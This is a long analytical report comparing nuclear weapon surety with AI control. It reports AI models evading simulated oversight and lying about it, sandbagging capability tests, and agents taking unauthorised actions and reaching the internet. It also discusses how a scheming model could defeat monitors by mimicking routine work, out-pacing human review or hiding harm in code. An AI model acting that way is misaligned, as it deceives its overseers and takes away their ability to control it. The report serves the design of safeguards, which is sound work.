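# AI Control and Nuclear Surety: Engineering Safety Around a Component That May Be Hostile

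## What nuclear surety and AI control are

Nuclear surety is the engineering that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless the proper authority has ordered it. American weapons laboratories developed it over several decades, and much of the public record comes from one of them, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and mechanical parts around the nuclear explosive. AI control, a much newer field, covers the safeguards a developer puts around an AI model on the assumption that the model may be working to defeat them. In both fields, engineers have to keep the dangerous part because the system is useless without it, but a nuclear explosive, unlike an AI model, cannot plan.

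### The parts of surety

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, defines surety as safety, security and use control, and adds that the US Department of Defense also counts reliability. Safety means that an accident does not set the weapon off. Security means that nobody steals or seizes it. Use control means that a person who has the weapon, perhaps legitimately, cannot fire it without authorisation. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, treats these as three disciplines and lists one group of specialists for weapon safety and another for use control and the simulation of adversaries.

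Sandia National Laboratories' 1999 brochure *What is Surety* sorts the same parts of surety by the conditions in which each must hold: reliability in normal environments, safety in abnormal ones, and security and use control in malevolent ones. Donnell defines an abnormal environment as one in which the weapon is expected to stay safe but not to stay fully reliable. The standard example is a burning aircraft. "Malevolent" refers to people. The scheme does not provide for a part of the weapon that deliberately works against the rest, because weapon parts cannot do that.

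Reliability can conflict with the other goals of nuclear surety, because every switch that stops an accidental firing might also stop an authorised one. Weapon engineers call this the always/never problem.

### From removable cores to the redesign of 1968

Crews kept the first nuclear weapons safe by leaving the nuclear material out of the bomb until shortly before use. Without that material, a bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Weaver's 2014 Sandia paper, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, dates the first recorded American accident to 13 February 1950, when the crew of a B-36 bomber in trouble over British Columbia dropped their weapon into the Pacific and bailed out. Four similar cases followed that year, and more than thirty accidents and lesser incidents occurred between 1951 and 1960. None of them carried a risk of nuclear detonation.

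In the late 1950s designers moved to the "sealed pit", a weapon that leaves the factory with its nuclear material already inside. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance, and the armed services could hold them ready for quick use. But the nuclear material could no longer be kept separate as a precaution, so whether a weapon was safe or armed now depended on a few switches.

Accidents could also operate the "ready/safe" switches, many of which ran on small motors that turned when the aircraft supplied 28 volts. A loose wire or a short circuit could supply the same voltage, and a crew member could enable the switch by bumping the control. Designers also fitted environmental sensing devices, usually accelerometers or barometers, which close a circuit only after the weapon has gone through the acceleration or reached the altitude of a real delivery. But a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft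 goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down under its parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, counted four safety mechanisms and found that the break-up and the fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a ready/safe switch set to "safe", which Jones described as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Such switches were not reliable, since Weaver reports that investigators had found several weapons that had flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

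The accidents that followed did more harm on the ground. In December 1964 a B-58 slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation back to the United States. Two years later another B-52 crashed near the air base at Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

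The redesign began in the same year, 1968. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental detonation, now known as the Walske criteria. Around the same time, Sandia formed a safety department to find out whether its designs were safe enough. The department concluded that nobody could tell, because too few weapons had been in accidents to support a statistical estimate and the range of possible accidents was too wide to list.

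So the engineers tested how components behave when they burn and break. Donnell writes that earlier designers had assumed, without technical evidence, that soldered joints would open in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. The tests undermined such assumptions by showing that circuit boards could melt and short to lines that the design kept apart, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow could force a switch closed. The department showed the wreckage to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials in what it called the "burned board room".

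Within two years Sandia had a new design philosophy, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Designers enclose the parts essential to a nuclear explosion and admit arming signals only through robust switches called strong links. They also include a weak link, a part necessary for detonation that an accident will destroy before it can break down the enclosure. Stevens dates the change to 1968 to 1972. The new designs reached the stockpile slowly because military approval and funding from Congress could take years, sometimes decades.

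Donnell counts 32 accidents that burned or detonated the conventional explosive in a weapon or released radioactive material. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion. In its brochure, Sandia National Laboratories names Palomares and Thule and then remarks that early safety designs "worked as intended". That is hard to accept for the whole period, because three of the four mechanisms at Goldsboro did not stop the sequence. Some of the good record before the redesign was probably luck, though nobody can calculate how much.

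### AI control and its vocabulary

An AI model, in this report, is software that learned its behaviour from very large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It becomes an AI agent when it is connected to tools that let it run code or change files with little human involvement.

In engineering, "control" has an older and broader meaning, which is regulating a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, starts from that meaning and then distinguishes a harder problem, how to control highly capable systems that may try to undermine the control. AI control in the narrow sense addresses this problem with safeguards meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model is trying to defeat the safeguards.

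A scheming model pursues aims that its developers did not intend and hides that it is doing so. This definition does not depend on whether the model has conscious experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, similarly defines the related term "deception" by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

A trusted model is one that its developers judge unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is too weak to scheme well. A model is untrusted if they cannot rule out that it is scheming. The label depends on the evidence available, so a harmless model may still be untrusted. The most capable models, which people most want to use, tend to be untrusted.

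In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews what an untrusted model does, and people investigate what it flags. In untrusted monitoring, the reviewer is another untrusted model, and the developer takes extra precautions in case the two collude. Trusted monitoring is still a subject of research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists using humans and weaker, relatively trusted systems to monitor smarter untrusted systems among the frontiers of the field, and cautions that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models either.

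A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards prevent harm when a red team of people or models acts as a hostile model. The result is supposed to hold whether or not the real model is hostile.

### Why developers assume a hostile model

Developers adopted this assumption largely because a model's good behaviour in tests had become weaker evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In laboratory settings, some have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and some have scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

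Passing a test of good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is harmless if a scheming model can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the odds that a model is scheming at one to a hundred. When the model passes, the developer should multiply those odds by the chance that a scheming model would pass, divided by the chance that a harmless one would. A scheming model that can recognise the test passes about as often as a harmless one, so the multiplier is close to one and the odds stay close to one to a hundred.

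Other ways to make a model safer or verify its safety also have limits. Penalising bad behaviour in training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, and can leave a model whose bad outputs the monitor misses. Looking inside the model may help, but the Singapore AI Safety Institute finds it unclear how much practical value current techniques add.

None of this shows that any deployed model is scheming. The experiments were artificial, and in one of them researchers told the model to reach its goal "at all costs". Some experts find it implausible that AI systems could ever escape human control, while others think this could end in human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so, but it relied on evidence from before December 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The case for AI control needs only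 the weaker premise that developers cannot currently rule out that a model is scheming, so it does not depend on settling this dispute.

Some companies' policies reflect this assumption more than others. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to handle severe risks from their most advanced models. In the report's comparison, Google's framework lists misalignment, a conflict between a model's goals and what people intend, as a separate risk. The frameworks of xAI and the Korean company Naver list loss of control, while Amazon's lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

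Meanwhile, AI models have gained more opportunities to cause harm. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, AI developers in 2026 use their own models throughout their organisations to build new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight. They deploy their most capable models internally first, before outsiders have any oversight of them.

### What writers on AI have taken from the nuclear record

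Many works compare AI with nuclear technology, but most do not compare AI control with nuclear surety. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four problem areas.

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology draw on the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign for secrecy about fission research before the first atomic bomb, and on the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Others draw on Cold War strategy. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts nuclear deterrence by having rival powers threaten to attack each other's critical AI infrastructure. A third group draws on treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compares advanced computer chips to fissile material, since both are physical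 inputs that governments can count and restrict. The most recent group concerns safety regulation within one country, and draws on the nuclear power industry's licensing, liability rules and incident reporting.

Critics object that the two technologies are too different for these lessons to carry over. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It provides concepts for thinking about strategy and warnings about what failed or would not transfer, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right for governance, but it helps engineers less, because a borrowed mechanism will work only if the two cases are alike in whatever respect it relies on.

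Hatz's review hardly mentions weapon surety. The closest work it covers is Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which is relevant to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation, so it is a form of use control. But Ding studies when rival states will share such technology and how much trust that takes. Hatz describes no work that compares the engineering of weapon surety with AI control, so anyone making that comparison has to argue for each parallel from scratch.

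When writers on AI say "nuclear safety" they usually mean reactors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares developers' frameworks with practice in aviation and nuclear power, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute cites jet engines and nuclear reactors as models of quantitative assurance. A reactor is designed to release energy continuously, and its operators must keep the process within limits and keep removing heat even after they shut it down. A nuclear weapon is inactive for almost all of its life, and its designers must make sure it stays inactive in a crash or a fire. Reactors also have no close counterpart to use control, because a power station has no single act that is forbidden until someone orders it.

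The brochure from Sandia National Laboratories draws the distinction differently, using four levels of surety. At the first, things work as expected and a warranty covers any failures. The second relies on trained people who step in, as in commercial flying, and the third on engineered protective measures, such as a reactor's automated cooling systems. The fourth relies as far as possible on the laws of nature and mathematics alone, and Sandia places modern nuclear weapons at this level. Sandia's top rating for its own product deserves some suspicion, but the third and fourth levels do differ, because a cooling system has to operate when needed, while a part that melts at a known temperature relies on a physical property.

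Sandia did not write its scale with AI control in mind, but by the scale's wording, a person who reviews an agent's actions would belong at the second level and an automatic block at the third. Nothing in AI control yet belongs at the fourth, because the methods that might give strong quantitative assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models do not work on them today.

The difference in level matters more when the hazard can choose what to do. The fall at Goldsboro defeated three safety mechanisms by accident and could not then target the fourth, whereas a scheming model might target the fourth first. Surety engineers developed their methods, from setting requirements to the final independent review, for a dangerous component that cannot plan. It is an open question which of those steps still work when the component can.

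## Stating what the system must always do and must never do

Work on a weapon's surety starts from the requirement that the weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to and must never detonate otherwise. Either half is easy to meet alone. An empty bomb case never detonates, and a bomb with its firing circuit permanently connected would nearly always go off on command. The always/never problem is that the same parts have to meet both halves. The name is common inside Sandia, which used it as the title of an internal documentary in 2010, according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*.

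If a switch jams, the weapon is a dud. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to put environmental sensing devices on ballistic missile warheads. According to Weaver, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability.

### The price of a switch

The Army was right that an extra switch reduces reliability, but the reduction can be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon works 95% of the time, and that designers add three parts that must also work for it to fire, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the weapon's reliability becomes 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 94.7%. Out of a thousand weapons ordered to fire, about 947 would work instead of 950.

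The Army's objection is stronger when the parts are worse. Three parts that each work 99% of the time would lower the weapon's reliability to about 92.2%, or 28 more duds per thousand weapons. A good switch therefore mostly answers the objection. A commander can also make up for three duds by assigning a few more weapons, but cannot make up for an accidental nuclear explosion.

Safety improvements were still delayed for years or decades, only partly because of reliability. Weaver also blames overconfidence. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, so officials could argue that careful design and strict procedures were already enough. Pride also contributed. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained the release of Stevens's history of safety work at Sandia, recounts that when Sandia staff presented the sensing devices to the military as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied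 that they had no "goof off" personnel.

Cost also slowed the adoption of Sandia's new design philosophy. Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet it in full, and both the Defense Department and the laboratories balked at the expense. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned in a letter that seven air-delivered weapon systems had safety problems serious enough to require retrofitting or retirement. Stevens remembered the response as "mostly delaying actions". The new designs arrived one weapon at a time, as the military replaced or modernised old systems. In 1990, more than two decades after Sandia first recommended the designs, only half of the weapons in the stockpile had them.

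How much a safeguard hampers the use of a weapon also depends on how the military plans to use it. For many years the Navy insisted on a removable part, without which a weapon could not fire, and the local commander kept that part until the decision to use the weapon. According to Stevens, the same arrangement was "intolerable" for missiles on submarines because it would have made them too slow to launch. So nobody can judge how much a safeguard would hamper a weapon until someone has written down what "always" means for that weapon, including how quickly it has to respond.

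### The price of a false alarm

An AI agent's safeguards can fail like a jammed switch, by stopping something harmless. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, people have about 1,000 harmless actions to review each day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or the full working day of ten or eleven people.

This monitor handles harmless actions correctly 99.9% of the time, the same rate as the good switch above. Switch failures would disable three weapons in a thousand, and only in a war that may never happen, but the monitor's errors take up 83 hours of work every day.

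The company could reduce the review time by setting the monitor to flag fewer actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one person could do the reviews in about eight hours. But a monitor that flags fewer harmless actions will usually also miss more harmful ones, so the change would make the "always" requirement easier to meet and the "never" requirement harder.

Developers already face this trade-off. Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and human reviewers are an additional expense. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI made its first controls on one long-running agent deliberately conservative, then tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since it began using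 the agent again internally. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few weeks without a serious failure provide little evidence about rare failures.

### When doing nothing is safe

A nuclear weapon is usually idle and is safe in that state, so its designers can block everything by default, and the blocking gets in the way only when the weapon is to be used. An AI agent is useful only while it acts, so blocking everything by default would make it useless.

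Stopping an agent can also do damage. If a safeguard halts an agent halfway through moving a customer database, the company may be left without a working copy. For "stop" to be the safe state, the developer has to arrange the work so that stopping at any point is harmless, for instance by keeping the old database until the new one is complete.

Carl Walske's 1968 letter, reproduced in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), gives weapon designers a further advantage. It requires full reliability only in normal environments, so in a fire the designers can give up "always" altogether and let the weapon destroy its own ability to work. "Always" and "never" therefore compete only in normal environments, which makes the problem much easier.

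AI developers can make a similar concession by listing the conditions in which an agent must stop, even if stopping disrupts the work. OpenAI has such a rule, although it does not describe it in these terms. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which means giving up "always" when they are in doubt.

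The concession helps AI developers less than it helps weapon designers. A fire heats a weapon whatever the weapon does, but a scheming model would try to make its behaviour look like ordinary work. If it succeeded, the condition for stopping it would never be met.

### Removing the exposure

Keeping the dangerous part away from where accidents happen sometimes avoids the trade-off. Wolfgang points out that only two American accidents spread nuclear material over a wide area, Palomares and Thule, and that both happened while the United States kept armed bombers constantly in the air. It ended this practice, called airborne alert, the day after the Thule crash in January 1968 and never resumed it. The change required no new parts in the weapons, but the military gave up some readiness because its bombers would now have to start from the ground.

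The government could do this in a day because it needed only an order. When Sandia and the federal energy agency reviewed the whole stockpile in the 1970s, they listed two other remedies, retrofitting weapons and retiring them, but both took far longer. Officials used the quick remedy again in 1990. Senior officials had sidestepped questions for years about the safety of the W69, a warhead on short-range missiles that B-52s carried. After Congress and the *Washington Post* took up the issue, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading those missiles on alert bombers in peacetime.

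In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each paused some training after their agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models it meant to release. It stopped their reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October.

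Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. The halt applied to the higher-risk training environments, and it is not clear whether all of them are back in use.

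Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November. He said that no specific incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

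A grounded bomber is still a usable weapon, but a paused training run produces nothing, so a company has a strong reason to end the pause soon. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the delay is fictitious. The article itself argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

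OpenAI's policy after its second pause is a closer match for the end of airborne alert. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access, which removes one source of danger while allowing the work to continue. It intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The policy was still in force in November, when the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

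However, it is harder to be sure that this exposure is gone with a model than with a bomber. Anyone at the base can see whether a bomber is on the ground, but keeping a model off the internet depends on a lot of software working as intended. The model that got out in September was training in an environment that OpenAI had believed was cut off.

### Two statements for an agent that edits code

Nobody could test a company's coding agent against a first-draft requirement such as "always help the engineers and never harm the company." Two reasonable people could watch the same day's work and disagree about whether the agent had complied.

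The 1968 requirement for weapons is a better model. In Wolfgang's summary, it defines a detonation as any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, so the forbidden event is unambiguous. The prohibition applies until the weapon receives a "prearm" signal, which in the original letter was the acceleration of launch. A separate military document describes the conditions the weapon may meet between the stockpile and the target. Walske also set a numerical limit, which a requirement for an agent would eventually need too.

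With invented details, the two statements for the coding agent might read as follows.

> When an engineer assigns a task in an approved code repository and the monitor and test system are both running, the agent must always return, within two hours, either a proposed change that passes the company's tests or a report that it could not finish.

> The system must never let a change by the agent reach the live service, or let any code or password leave the company's network through the agent, unless a named engineer has approved that exact change or transfer.

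The first statement stops applying when the monitor fails, just as a weapon's reliability requirement does in a fire. The second applies even when the monitor is down or an outsider has tampered with the agent's instructions. It must also apply when the model itself is trying to cause the forbidden event. To cover that case, it must go further than the 1968 text, which covers detonations "due to" malfunctioning components, because a scheming model may pursue the wrong goal without malfunctioning.

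The "never" statement does not mention the model's motives. An engineer can check whether a password left the network without knowing whether the model meant any harm, and an honest mistake counts as a breach just as sabotage does. IT Brief New Zealand describes one such mistake, in which OpenAI's agent found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran. On a disposable test machine, such a command would waste an hour of someone's time, and the company can leave it out of the "never" statement. If the agent can reach the machines that run the live service, the company should include it.

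The "never" statement should be kept for events that the company could not undo. It should not include a rule that the agent must never write code with a security flaw. Human programmers write flawed code all the time, and an agent could be sure of obeying this rule only by writing nothing. A flaw in a proposed change does no damage until someone releases it, so avoiding flaws belongs with the ordinary standards for good work.

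A short "never" statement also takes less work to enforce. Suppose the million daily actions lead to 200 proposed changes. At five minutes each, engineers would spend about 17 hours a day approving them, compared with 83 hours reviewing the monitor's false alarms. The company might still want the monitor, because approval is a weaker safeguard here than it is for a weapon. A weapon's arming signal only has to convey that someone intends to use the weapon, whereas an engineer approving a change also has to understand it, and a scheming model could write a change whose harm the engineer would miss in five minutes of reading.

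## Deciding whether to plan for accidents, outsiders, insiders or a subverted part

The coding agent's "never" statement prohibits sending any password out of the company's network through the agent without approval, but it doesn't identify what might cause a leak. The agent might copy a password into a public log by mistake. An outsider might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, or an employee might tell the agent to send the password out. The model might also be scheming. The company has to decide which causes to plan for, because a safeguard that stops one may not stop another.

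### How nuclear practice divides the work

The United States assigns different nuclear weapons threats to different programmes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, works under the Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), approved that August. Safety covers accidents and mistakes, security covers people trying to reach a weapon, and use control covers people who already have one. A fourth programme, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, deals with parts and processes that an enemy has secretly corrupted.

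A hostile insider can fall under several of these programmes. The Department also screens workers through its Human Reliability Program, and use control has to stop a worker who passed the screening and then turned hostile.

The Department distinguishes safety from use control by intent. Connecting the wrong cable is a safety matter if the technician does it by mistake, and a use control matter if the technician does it to set off the weapon. Knowingly skipping a step to save time is still a safety matter, because the technician does not intend to compromise the weapon's surety.

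The two programmes also have different kinds of target. The Department limits the probability of a premature detonation to one in a million per accident, but for use control it sets classified delay times. Stevens explains in his history of Sandia that the risk of unauthorised use depends on the threat, so engineers could not give it a meaningful probability and worked through threat scenarios instead.

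A delay time does not depend on how likely an attack is, but a delay helps only if someone notices the attempt and responds in time. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes. A thief who tries one per second needs about eleven and a half days to try them all, which gives guards time to retake the weapon. An AI agent that could try a thousand per second would need less than 17 minutes. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false, so the agent could open the lock before they had to act.

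The removable cores of the early bombs show how much a safeguard's strength depends on the threat. Stevens calls their protection against nuclear detonation absolute, except against deliberate human acts. Someone who obtained the core from its civilian custodian could insert it into the bomb.

### Random failure and deliberate failure

Suppose one input in a million defeats a safeguard. An accident that produces one input at random has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating it, but someone who knows that input succeeds every time. The safeguard's failure rate in accidents is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would stop an informed adversary.

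An adversary who doesn't know the input can search for it. Each random try fails with probability 0.999999. A million independent tries all fail with probability 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the adversary succeeds about 63% of the time. If it never repeats an input, it is certain to succeed by the millionth try.

These figures assume that nobody notices the failed tries. If each failed try has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and the first alarm ends the search, the adversary gets about 100 tries on average, and its chance of success falls from 63% to about one in 10,000. Making the dangerous input ten times rarer, with no alarm, would only lower the chance from 63% to about 10%. Alarms on failed tries don't help against an adversary that already knows the input, because its first try works.

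The accident figure can mislead even when a hostile model is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is scheming, knows the input and will use it. The safeguard then has about a 1% chance of failing, ten thousand times the accident figure. Making the safeguard more robust against accidents would barely change that 1%.

Most real adversaries know something about the safeguards they face, but not everything. A coding agent may know more than an outside hacker, because its job may include reading the code that implements the company's safeguards.

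### Nuclear Enterprise Assurance

A corrupted part inside a weapon is the closest thing in nuclear practice to a hostile AI model, although NNSA does not make that comparison. NNSA's primer of April 2026 describes Nuclear Enterprise Assurance as a programme to prevent, detect or mitigate threats to the weapons and the systems that support them. It also sets out a ten-year strategy for cyber risks in the equipment that makes and tests weapon parts and in the computing inside the weapons. Many weapons in the stockpile date from the 1970s and 1980s, when designers used little digital technology. NNSA is adding more as it updates components.

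The primer defines subversion and sabotage as malicious acts meant to degrade or disrupt a weapon's reliability and performance. The main worry is therefore a weapon that fails when ordered to fire, which violates the "always" half of the requirement. This makes sense if the likely saboteur is an enemy state, which would benefit if American weapons failed in a war. The enemy might not need to damage the weapons. The Department of Energy counts the perception alone that a critical part is not working as a way of denying authorised use.

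AI control mostly deals with the "never" half. A companion order, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), comes closer to this concern because it requires protection against components with malicious content that could override use control. But the primer's narrower worry also applies to AI, because a scheming model that deliberately did poor safety research could do serious damage without causing a forbidden event.

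Nuclear Enterprise Assurance is not yet a mature model for AI developers to copy. In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared NNSA's cybersecurity with six basic risk management practices, such as assigning responsibilities and continuously monitoring risks. NNSA had fully adopted four of the six for ordinary computing, including the computers engineers use to design weapons, and none for manufacturing equipment. It had adopted or begun most of them for the computing inside weapons, but had no strategy for managing the risk there.

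GAO also found weak oversight of suppliers. The contractors that run NNSA's laboratories and plants rely on thousands of subcontractors. Three of the seven contractors did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. GAO cites press reports that a 2021 ransomware attack on one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, led to invoices for NNSA contracts being posted publicly.

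NNSA agreed with GAO's recommendations. A 2023 follow-up, also titled *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, reported that the work was still at an early stage and that NNSA had not finished its inventory of the systems at risk. GAO examined management practices, so its findings are not evidence that anyone has corrupted a weapon. The findings are also more than three years old, and the new strategy covers the two areas where NNSA had done least. It is unclear how much NNSA has since put into practice.

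Other parts of the nuclear establishment have also been slow to add cyber threats to surety. The Department of Defense has revised its four surety standards to address surety and cybersecurity risks together. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official there, said the standards had not changed substantively since 1960.

The test equipment matters as much as the parts. According to GAO, NNSA's sites have thousands of different tester systems, and engineers use the results to certify weapons and assess their surety. Someone who corrupted a tester could get a bad part approved. AI developers run a similar risk when they use models to automate safety evaluation, because the model doing the evaluation could be scheming.

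Inspectors of weapon parts can compare a part with its design. The Department of Energy requires regular checks to confirm that use control devices meet their specifications and "have not been altered". AI developers have no such specification for a model's inner workings, because these come from training rather than a written design. Training itself may also produce a scheming model, in which case there would be no alteration to find. Even for weapon parts, the Department still lists efficient ways of detecting subversion among its research goals.

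A corrupted chip is also less flexible than a scheming model. It carries out a plan that somebody made before installing it, and that person may have had to guess what the safeguards would be. A scheming model could make its plan after seeing the safeguards.

### Why insiders may be the closest match

AI control can borrow methods from fields other than nuclear weapons. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris compares AI control, his research field, with several older ones. He thinks the closest match is the effort to stop employees from abusing their access to computer systems. A bank has to let its tellers into customer accounts, and an AI developer has to give an agent enough access to do its work, but more access makes either of them more dangerous as well as more useful.

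The employer can also arrange the work so that abuse is harder. A software company can give engineers a tool that performs only the operations they usually need, instead of full access to the machines that run a live service. Emergencies will sometimes require more access, but they are rare enough that a second engineer can approve it each time. Shlegeris thinks developers can limit AI agents in similar ways.

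An insider also has a strong reason to avoid getting caught. A blocked outside hacker can return under another name, but an employee caught stealing loses all access and may face prosecution. Shlegeris expects a scheming model to behave more like the employee, since its position becomes much worse once its developer knows it is scheming. In the search example above, a 1% chance of an alarm protected the system only because the first alarm ended the search, an assumption that fits insiders better than outsiders.

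A model is easier to control than an employee in some ways and harder in others. A developer can watch everything a model does and retrain it for new procedures, whereas an employer can't watch employees after they go home, and they may resent new rules. But developers know less about a model's possible motives than employers know about their staff's. And while it is very unlikely that most employees of a large company are spies, all copies of one model may be scheming together.

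Shlegeris finds the study of insiders more useful for designing safeguards than for assessing how well they work. As far as he knows, companies evaluate their protection against insiders with checklists, common sense and some red-teaming. Safety engineering, which is used to prevent plane crashes and chemical plant explosions, is more methodical about showing that a failure is very unlikely. He still considers it a weaker match for AI control than the study of insiders, because it mostly deals with unexpected interactions between the parts of a complex system, usually without an adversary.

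Shlegeris has a similar reservation about computer security. It has adversaries, but its failures usually come from interactions between parts that engineers can understand separately. He thinks an AI system has far fewer parts, and that people understand them far less. One reader objected that a model has an enormous number of parts if each numerical parameter counts as one. Shlegeris replied that thinking about a model at that level does not help judge the risk.

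He considers AI control closest in method to adversarial risk analysis, a little-known field that uses game theory to plan defences. Los Angeles airport, for instance, reportedly randomised where it placed its security resources so that a terrorist could not exploit a fixed pattern. But such calculations require a good idea of what the attacker can do, and developers know less about what a scheming model can do.

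Shlegeris guesses that physical security has few general methods to offer. This is his least certain judgement because, by his own account, he knows little about the field beyond some American regulations that describe the attackers a nuclear power plant must withstand.

He does not discuss nuclear weapon surety, to which part of his objection to safety engineering does not apply. Weapon safety does not assume an adversary, but use control and Nuclear Enterprise Assurance do. The Department of Energy also requires formal evaluations of whether the controls on its weapon work adequately protect against deliberate acts. These evaluations cover the processes, tools, testers and buildings, and go beyond the informal checks he describes. However, outsiders cannot easily judge their quality because basic figures, such as the delay times, are secret.

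### The case for safety engineering

Other researchers want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare a takeover by a misaligned AI with a nuclear reactor meltdown. Both involve a useful technology whose worst accidents could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. They argue that developers should document how they manage such risks, partly because good records help courts and insurers tell careful companies from careless ones.

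Their cautionary example is Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. According to research they cite, the way Japan governed the industry encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", and serious problems persisted while operators followed the formal procedures. Their positive example is aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires engineers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it.

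They also point to a 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues, who applied two established hazard-analysis methods to the process of building machine-learning systems. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in how a system is controlled. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step can fail and the consequences. Both methods uncovered hazards, but developers would also have to monitor the systems continuously after deployment.

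Much of this is compatible with Shlegeris's view, since good records and outside checks are useful whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. Kierans and colleagues also consider attackers. They include cybersecurity among their models and note that nuclear operators can be liable for harm by third parties they failed to keep out. The disagreement matters more when engineers rank failures by how often they happen.

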